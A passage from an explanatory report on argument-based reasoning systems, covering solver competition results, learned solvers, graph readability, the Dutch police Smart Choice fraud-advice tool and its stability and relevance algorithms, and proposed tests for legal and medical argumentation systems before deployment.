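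|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, complete | Scallop, 304 of 322 | 225 | 226 |
| Credulous, stable | Scallop, 310 | 178 | 241 |
| Credulous, semi-stable | Scallop, 303 | 214 | 220 |
| Ideal | Fargo-Timelimited, 301 | 299 | 295 |
| Sceptical, preferred | Fargo-Timelimited, 306 | 304 | 298 |
| Sceptical, stable | Scallop, 307 | 189 | 168 |
| Sceptical, semi-stable | Fargo-Timelimited, 296 | 295 | 289 |

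The best solvers missed 4% to 8% of the answers. Some of these may not be errors, because the organisers could not establish the right answer to 66 questions. HARPER++ did almost as well as the winner on sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, so the grounded extension often gives the right answer there. HARPER++ did badly under the stable semantics. One reason may be that the grounded extension cannot show when no stable extension exists. In that case, every argument counts as sceptically accepted and none as credulously accepted.

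Counting correct answers can overstate how good a solver is. If only 5% of the arguments in a test are acceptable, a program that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. For 2027, ICCMA plans a new scoring method for heuristic solvers, closer to those used in machine learning.

Learned solvers use pattern recognition to predict which arguments are acceptable. The model in *Deep Learning for Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2020) gives each argument a list of numbers, repeatedly updates the lists by passing messages along the attacks between arguments, and then turns each list into an estimate of how likely the argument is to be acceptable. Training adjusts the updates until the estimates match the answers of an exact solver.

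*Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Gehlot, Rapberger and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results of models that predict which arguments are acceptable. An early one from 2019 cut the time for a whole test set from over an hour to under half a second. It was right about 80% of the time, but its F1 score for finding acceptable arguments was below 0.4, so its accuracy overstates how well it found them. The best model in *Graph Convolutional Networks and Graph Attention Networks for Approximating Arguments Acceptability* (2024) reached about 87% accuracy on competition data.

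Gehlot and colleagues built the first learned solver for assumption-based frameworks. To construct a stable extension, it repeatedly accepts the assumption with the highest estimate and simplifies the framework accordingly, so an early mistake affects every later step. Its F1 score was 0.85 for frameworks with ten statements but only about 0.58 for large ones. On 15 especially difficult frameworks, it took 192 seconds on average, compared with 435 for ASPforABA, but it got only 77% of the assumptions right.

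That is a poor trade for a system meant to give reasons people can inspect. If a neural network answers only "yes", without an extension, the system has no basis for an explanation that a pharmacist could challenge. A safer design would have the learned solver propose a set of arguments and an exact program check it. Checking that a set is admissible is quick even when finding one is hard, and an admissible set proves that each argument in it is credulously accepted under the preferred semantics. If the check fails, the system can use an exact solver instead.

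### When the reader becomes the limit

The smallest abstract frameworks in the competition had 100 arguments. The largest that Cramer and Guillaume gave their students had eight, and the students' answers still often differed from the results of the semantics. A solver may easily handle a policy of several hundred rules, the size that rAIson's makers say it supports, but such a policy may be far too large for a person to read as a single graph.

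Lehtonen and colleagues call argument graphs "accessible and user-friendly" because they show relations that the rules leave implicit. This is true of the penicillin example, but anyone checking the blood sample would rather read 20 rules than 2,066 arguments. An interface can reduce the graph by showing only the arguments that lead to the one in question through a chain of attacks, but in a densely connected graph that may still be most of them.

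Clustering goes further by drawing several arguments as one box. A bad choice of clusters can change the apparent result. After the family doctor withdraws her report, *a* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *c*, and the system accepts penicillin. A designer might put *a* and *c* in one box because both favour penicillin. The box and *b* would then attack each other, so the reader would see a dilemma that doesn't exist.

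A safer method is to put arguments in the same box only if they belong to the same cycle of attacks. Before the doctor's withdrawal, this puts *a* and *d* in one box, which a designer could label "Whose test was it?". The box attacks the allergy entry, which attacks the guideline. The graph of boxes has no cycles, so people can read it from one end to the other and open a box for details. The label must also show that the question is undecided, or readers may assume that the attack succeeds.

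An author can apply the same idea while writing the rules, by dividing them into modules. An allergy module could contain all the rules about records, tests and mix-ups, but pass only one conclusion to the treatment module, whether penicillin is safe for this patient. An allergy specialist can then check the first module and an infection specialist the second. Modules also reduce the number of combinations to review. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, but if they are divided into four modules of five, there are only 40 pairs of conditions within modules and six pairs of modules to review. This works only if the modules affect each other solely through the conclusions they pass on. If even one priority let a treatment rule override an allergy rule, the author would also have to review some pairs of conditions from different modules.

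A program can test any simplified graph by computing its extensions and comparing them with those of the full graph. If the merged box for *a* and *c* is undecided while the full graph accepts both arguments, the simplification is unsafe to show.

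## Systems in real use and how to judge them

A small argument-based system can serve the public. The Dutch police advise victims of online trade fraud, such as customers of fake web shops, with the "Smart Choice tool", a program that has only 43 rules. The tool has been in use since September 2019, according to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. In her doctoral thesis on the methods behind the tool, *Arguing with incomplete information*, Odekerken (2024) reports more than 300,000 uses.

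The police needed the tool because victims often left out legally relevant facts. Before then, analysts often had to contact people for the missing details. Bex (2023), in *The National Police Lab AI*, puts the number of reports at more than 40,000 a year.

### From a complaint to advice

Suppose someone writes that he ordered a games console from a seller on eBay, agreed to have it posted, and has received nothing after two weeks. He doesn't mention whether he paid. The tool then works in five steps:

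1. It searches the text for fixed patterns of words that indicate facts, such as "the product did not arrive".
2. It shows him these facts, and he corrects any mistakes.
3. It builds arguments from the confirmed facts and the legal rules, and checks whether any further fact could change its advice.
4. If so, it picks out the questions that could still matter and asks the one with the highest priority, perhaps whether he paid. It then repeats step 3.
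5. When no further fact could change the advice, it stops and gives the advice with a reason.

The tool may advise him to report the fraud or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk. He can ignore the advice, and the police process every report regardless of what it was.

The developers wrote the rules with police fraud experts and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. The top rule follows Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Lower rules connect these terms to 15 facts that an ordinary person can confirm or deny. The rules use a simple form of ASPIC+ with the grounded semantics, and no rule has priority over another.

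### Stability and relevance

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the definitions of a stable conclusion and a relevant fact. Let K be the set of known facts and Q the set of all facts that someone could still supply, including the negation of each. A possible future is any set K′ without contradictions such that K ⊆ K′ ⊆ Q. A conclusion is stable if its status (accepted, rejected, undecided or "no argument for it") is the same in every possible future. A missing fact is relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of additional facts that would make the conclusion stable.

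Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with four rules about a suspicious web shop:

- similar address ⇒ imitation
- imitation ⇒ deception
- prices too low ⇒ deception
- trusted ⇒ ¬deception

"Imitation" means that the shop's address is a misspelling of a popular shop's address and not an original company name. "Trusted" means that a trustmark company has registered the shop. The rules are equally strong, but a confirmed fact always defeats a conclusion drawn from a rule. So far, the police know only that the address is similar to a popular shop's.

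| Further facts | Is "deception" accepted? | Could this change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, for example if the shop is trusted |
| Not trusted | Yes | Yes, if the address is not an imitation |
| Not trusted, prices too low | Yes | No |
| Not an imitation, prices normal | No | No |
| Trusted, prices too low | Undecided | No |

Either of two minimal sets of facts would make the acceptance of "deception" stable: "not trusted" with "imitation", or "not trusted" with "prices too low". So all three facts are relevant at the start. Once the police know that the shop is not trusted and its prices are too low, they don't need to ask about the address.

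A stable conclusion can still be wrong. Stability means only that no fact in Q can change the conclusion under the current rules. It doesn't rule out a false answer, a bad rule or a relevant fact that nobody thought to include in Q.

### Fast enough for a conversation

With no facts known, the police rules allow 5,443,200 possible futures. If each of the 15 facts could independently be true, false or unknown, there would be 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, but the developers marked some combinations as contradictory. For example, someone who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery.

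Odekerken and colleagues proved that, under the previous section's definitions, deciding stability is coNP-complete and deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so relevance is probably harder to decide. To decide relevance, the program has to find a set of facts that makes the conclusion stable only if the set includes the fact in question, and checking stability is already hard. Computing the conclusion's status for one fixed set of facts takes only polynomial time, because their method works with rules and doesn't build every argument.

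The relevance program proposes a set of facts and tests whether it makes the conclusion stable. If it finds a future in which the conclusion's status differs, it discards every set of facts contained in that future, because none could make the conclusion stable either. This often removes many candidates at once. The programs were tested on 351 situations based on the police rules and on larger artificial rule sets, with a limit of ten minutes each.

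| Task | Police rules, average | Police rules, longest | Largest artificial size at which every case was solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of all statements | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 5,000 statements |
| The same, allowing for priorities | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2,500 |
| Relevance of one fact | 0.17 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 90 |
| The same, allowing for priorities | 0.35 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 80 |

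By the same count, which includes negations, the police rules contain 60 statements. Checking stability would stay fast if the police added many more, but checking relevance exactly might not. Finding all the relevant facts also takes longer than checking whether one fact is relevant, especially at the start of a conversation, when few facts are known.

The developers built the tool before these exact programs existed, so it used approximate methods. In Odekerken's thesis, the approximate stability check took an average of 1.7 milliseconds per set of facts, across 160,000 sets. In the 2025 tests, it gave the wrong result for 69 of 1,689 conclusions from the police rules, or about 4%. It sometimes misses that a conclusion is stable but never calls an unstable one stable. The citizen may therefore have to answer an unnecessary question, but the check won't end the conversation too early.

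### What 85% agreement means

Police analysts judge the complaints, typically without relying on the tool's advice. According to Odekerken, their judgments match it in around 85% of cases. Some disagreements are not errors by the tool. For instance, analysts may have learned since the complaint that a web shop is fraudulent.

More seriously, the figure excludes people who follow advice not to report. In the experiments on citizens' trust described earlier, Bex reports that 20% to 35% of participants still filed a report after the system advised against it and explained why. If real users behave the same way, then of every 200 people who get this advice, 130 to 160 will not file a report, and no analyst will check whether the advice was right. Better explanations could increase the number of unchecked cases by persuading more people to follow the advice.

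The 85% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of submitted complaints were real fraud, a program that told everyone to report would agree with the analysts 80% of the time. The police could settle both points by having analysts judge a random sample of everyone who used the tool, including those who left, and publishing the results separately for each kind of advice.

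Users gave the tool an average of 4.3 out of 5 in a poll that appeared immediately after they used it. The police also asked TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study whether people could understand and use the tool, and followed its recommendations on language and design. These results are good evidence that people can complete the questions, but they don't show whether the advice is correct.

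### Other systems, from prototype to service

The table compares the Smart Choice tool with four other systems.

| System and task | Who supplied the knowledge | Test cases | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Choice: advise fraud victims | Developers with police experts and prosecutors | Submitted complaints | About 85% agreement with analysts | In public use since 2019 |
| Police web-shop classifier: identify fraudulent shops | Developers with police analysts | Informal evaluation | 90% accuracy on fraudulent shops | Implemented at the police, with analysts checking its advice |
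| Human rights model: decide fair-trial cases | Researchers with legal experts | Decided court cases | 97% match with the court | Research tool tried by users |
| GAID: list possible gynaecological diagnoses | A junior doctor drafted it and a senior doctor certified it | 50 past patients | Average closeness to a consultant of 0.87 | Tested on past records |
| COGNICA assistant: diagnose and treat schwannomatosis | Official medical guidelines | Trial with clinical experts | No figures as of May 2026 | On trial |

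The Dutch police have explored other uses, including a search system for types of crime and a flexible to-do list for officers (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023, *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*).

#### The web-shop classifier

This system, which inspired the fraud example in the section on explanations, combines rules with past cases. Odekerken and Bex's *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* describes how it collects facts from a shop's website and from outside organisations. Rules turn these facts into "factors" for or against the shop. For example, if the site displays a trustmark logo but the trustmark company has no record of the shop, the system infers that the logo is fake. An analyst who checks the site and finds no such logo can overrule the system.

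The system then compares the shop with earlier ones. A past decision that a shop was fraudulent applies to a new shop if the new shop has all the bad factors of the old one and no good factor that the old one lacked. Suppose the police judged a shop fraudulent because of a fake logo and an invalid tax number. A new shop with both of these and unrealistically low prices is at least as bad, so it counts as fraudulent. If the new shop also has a valid company registration that the old one lacked, the old decision does not apply. If no other past decision applies either, an analyst decides, and that decision becomes a new precedent.

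The 90% result is hard to interpret. Bex describes the evaluation as informal and gives the figure as accuracy on fraudulent shops, which could mean either that 90% of the shops the system called fraudulent were fraudulent or that it caught 90% of the fraudulent ones. The difference matters to honest shopkeepers because the police take fraudulent sites offline.

Having a person check every result protects that shopkeeper but uses up much of the time the system was meant to save. One comment from the evaluation was "I have to check the website myself anyway." Bex concludes that the system is useful but that the police would have to change how they work.

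#### Human rights cases

ANGELIC is a method for turning legislation and case law into a layered model in which the court's decision depends on legal issues, the issues on factors, and the factors on the facts of the case. The model is an abstract dialectical framework, a variant of Dung's graphs in which each node has its own logical condition for acceptance. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) applies the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. On the first pass, the resulting tool matched 97% of the court's decisions.

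Collenette and colleagues report that machine-learning systems generally predict 70% to 85% of case outcomes correctly on historical data. One of these systems, JURI Says, also predicted new cases as the court decided them. By July 2022 its overall accuracy was 59.1%, and its monthly accuracy had ranged from 87.2% in January 2021 to 48.9% in November 2021. Collenette and colleagues attribute such declines partly to changes in the law and in how courts interpret it.

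The difference between 97% and 59.1% exaggerates the advantage of argumentation. The argument-based tool asks a person about the case, and the answers already contain much of the legal judgement. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the questions in the earlier version required a good deal of knowledge of the Convention. With an expert's help, they added simpler questions, and a small group of lawyers responded very positively. JURI Says, by contrast, was tested on cases that the court decided after the system was built. A fair comparison would give both systems the same new cases and the same information, and have someone who did not build the model answer the questions.

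The argument model's explanations are a clearer advantage. The main finding of *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) is that legal experts disagree with the reasons extracted from models that predict the court's decisions. A lawyer may also disagree with the argument model's reasons, but those reasons did produce its answer.

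The method can also help before a case reaches a judge. Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues built one tool to reduce the number of wrongly completed application forms and another to identify claims that the court cannot admit. Both are closer to what the Smart Choice tool does, and their mistakes may be easier to correct than a wrong prediction about a whole case.

#### Medical diagnosis

The knowledge in GAID, the gynaecology assistant from earlier sections, comes from clinical guidelines and research. In *Gynaecological Artificial Intelligence Diagnostics (GAID) GAID and Its Performance as a Tool*, Tanos, Yiangou and colleagues (2024) tested it on 50 patients chosen at random from a database of 10,000. They compared its list of possible diseases with a senior consultant's at three stages, as more information became available. The average score rose from 0.563 to 0.685, then to 0.87.

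The score is not the percentage of correct diagnoses. If the consultant lists e diseases, GAID lists s, and c appear on both lists, it is

(c / e) × (137 − (s − e)) / 137

where 137 is the number of diseases GAID covers. Suppose the consultant suspects one disease and GAID lists that disease and 19 others. The score is 118/137, or 0.86, although a doctor would find a list of 20 much less useful than a list of two. A better report would give the share of patients whose disease was on the list and the average length of the list. It would also use confirmed diagnoses where possible, since the consultant can be wrong too. Tanos and colleagues say that larger studies are necessary.

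The COGNICA assistant covers a much narrower subject, schwannomatosis, a rare condition that causes tumours on nerves. Koumi and Kakas report that clinical experts in the disease are trying it in a real-life setting. Because the assistant starts from official guidelines, an outside doctor can compare each rule with its source. The trial should still count errors in diagnosis and treatment separately, because a correct diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment if one exception is missing.

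### Tests before putting a system into service

A high score in one of these studies is not enough reason to use a system. The five cases suggest five tests that a hospital, court or police force could run before using one.

| Test | Systems with evidence |
|---|---|
| Does it agree with experts on cases they decided independently? | Human rights model; Smart Choice and GAID in part |
| Does it handle unusual cases? | Smart Choice, for advice against reporting |
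| Can the builders trace each error to its cause? | GAID in part; the web-shop classifier's design allows it |
| How much does an update cost? | Smart Choice and GAID describe updates but give no hours or prices |
| Is it better than simpler rules or a language model? | Human rights model against machine learning; COGNICA against an old language model |

#### Cases that experts have decided

The experts should decide the test cases without seeing the system's answers, and they should not be the people who wrote its rules. At least two should judge each case, because disagreement between them shows how much accuracy anyone can expect. The human rights model comes closest to meeting this standard, since the court reached its decisions without the model. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* now provides a collection of Article 6 cases with detailed labels for testing other systems, but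 the labels come from an ANGELIC model, so they may miss considerations that the model omits.

The number of cases limits what a test can prove. If a system makes no errors in 50 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be almost 6%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without an error.

#### Unusual cases

Random cases mostly test common situations. GAID was tested on 50 patients, so at least 87 of its 137 diseases were not the main diagnosis of any test patient. For a system of this size, doctors should add test patients with rare diseases and others with combinations of conditions that activate conflicting rules.

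A small rule system permits a much stronger test, because a program can check every possible set of facts. The police rules allow 5,443,200 sets, which would take less than three hours to check at 1.7 milliseconds each. Nobody could read that many results, but the program can reduce them to the smallest sets of facts that settle each kind of advice. The developers of the police system did this for the advice not to report. They found few enough sets to write an explanation for each by hand, so a person has considered every one. Reviewing the other kinds of advice in the same way would complete the test.

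#### Errors and their causes

When the system gives a wrong answer, the builders should first correct the facts and run it again. If the answer is now right, the program misread the case or someone gave it false information. If the answer is still wrong, they should check whether the system produced an argument for the right answer. If it didn't, a rule is missing or has the wrong conditions. If it did but that argument lost, the fault is in a priority or in an argument against it. The builders should also record cases where new information arrived later, so that they don't change a sound rule to fit facts the system could not have known.

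Argument-based systems should have their greatest advantage over neural networks here. The web-shop classifier's design lets an analyst correct a fact and see whether the result changes. Tanos and colleagues used disagreements with the consultant to find and improve particular tables. For a system to pass the test, its makers would have to publish how many errors had each cause and how many recurred after the repair.

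#### The cost of an update

A small change proved difficult when the police decided to accept reports of attempted fraud, where the buyer realises something is wrong and doesn't pay. The police already had a rule that victims must wait at least five days after the promised delivery date. Failing to wait would also block reports of attempts if it counted against any report, but not if it counted only against the conclusion that fraud took place. Odekerken reports that the experts found it hard to say whether the waiting rule should apply to attempts, and that people without training in logic struggled to foresee what a counterargument would affect.

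The developers helped them by showing the effect of each fact on a diagram and asking for decisions on example cases. A buyer should ask for a demonstration of this kind before signing a contract. The buyer would give the supplier a realistic policy change, then record the hours of expert and programmer time it took, the number of old test cases whose answers changed, and how many of those changes were mistakes.

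Some updates to the web-shop classifier take little extra work, because analysts can add precedents in the course of their work. They can also record a new factor, but an AI specialist has to write the program that detects it automatically. The police need to know how long writing that program takes, because fraudsters adapt to detection systems.

#### Simpler rules and language models

The Smart Choice rules have no priorities and produce at most 126 arguments, so a programmer could probably get the same advice from an ordinary rule program. According to the Algorithm Register, the tool is smarter than a simple decision tree because it can explain which legal rules led to a question and why another question is unnecessary. These explanations are a benefit if people use them, but the police should measure that benefit. A team could build the ordinary program from the same policy, then test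 both versions with the same complaints and the same policy change.

The police considered machine learning early on but rejected it for good reasons. It gave advice without detecting that complaints were incomplete, its advice was hard to explain, and the police lacked reliable training examples because analysts had often had no time to ask every relevant question. But those experiments predate the tool's 2019 launch, and current language models can follow a written policy and ask their own questions without such training data. Koumi and Kakas's comparison of COGNICA with o3-mini, described earlier, tested only whether an old model would answer "maybe".

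For a useful comparison, the police would give a current language model their policy and have it question the same complainants, played by people who know the facts of real cases. They would count wrong advice, unnecessary questions, and complaints that get different advice when reworded. They should also test a combination in which the language model replaces the fixed word patterns that extract facts from the complaint, while the citizen still confirms those facts and the 43 rules still determine the advice.
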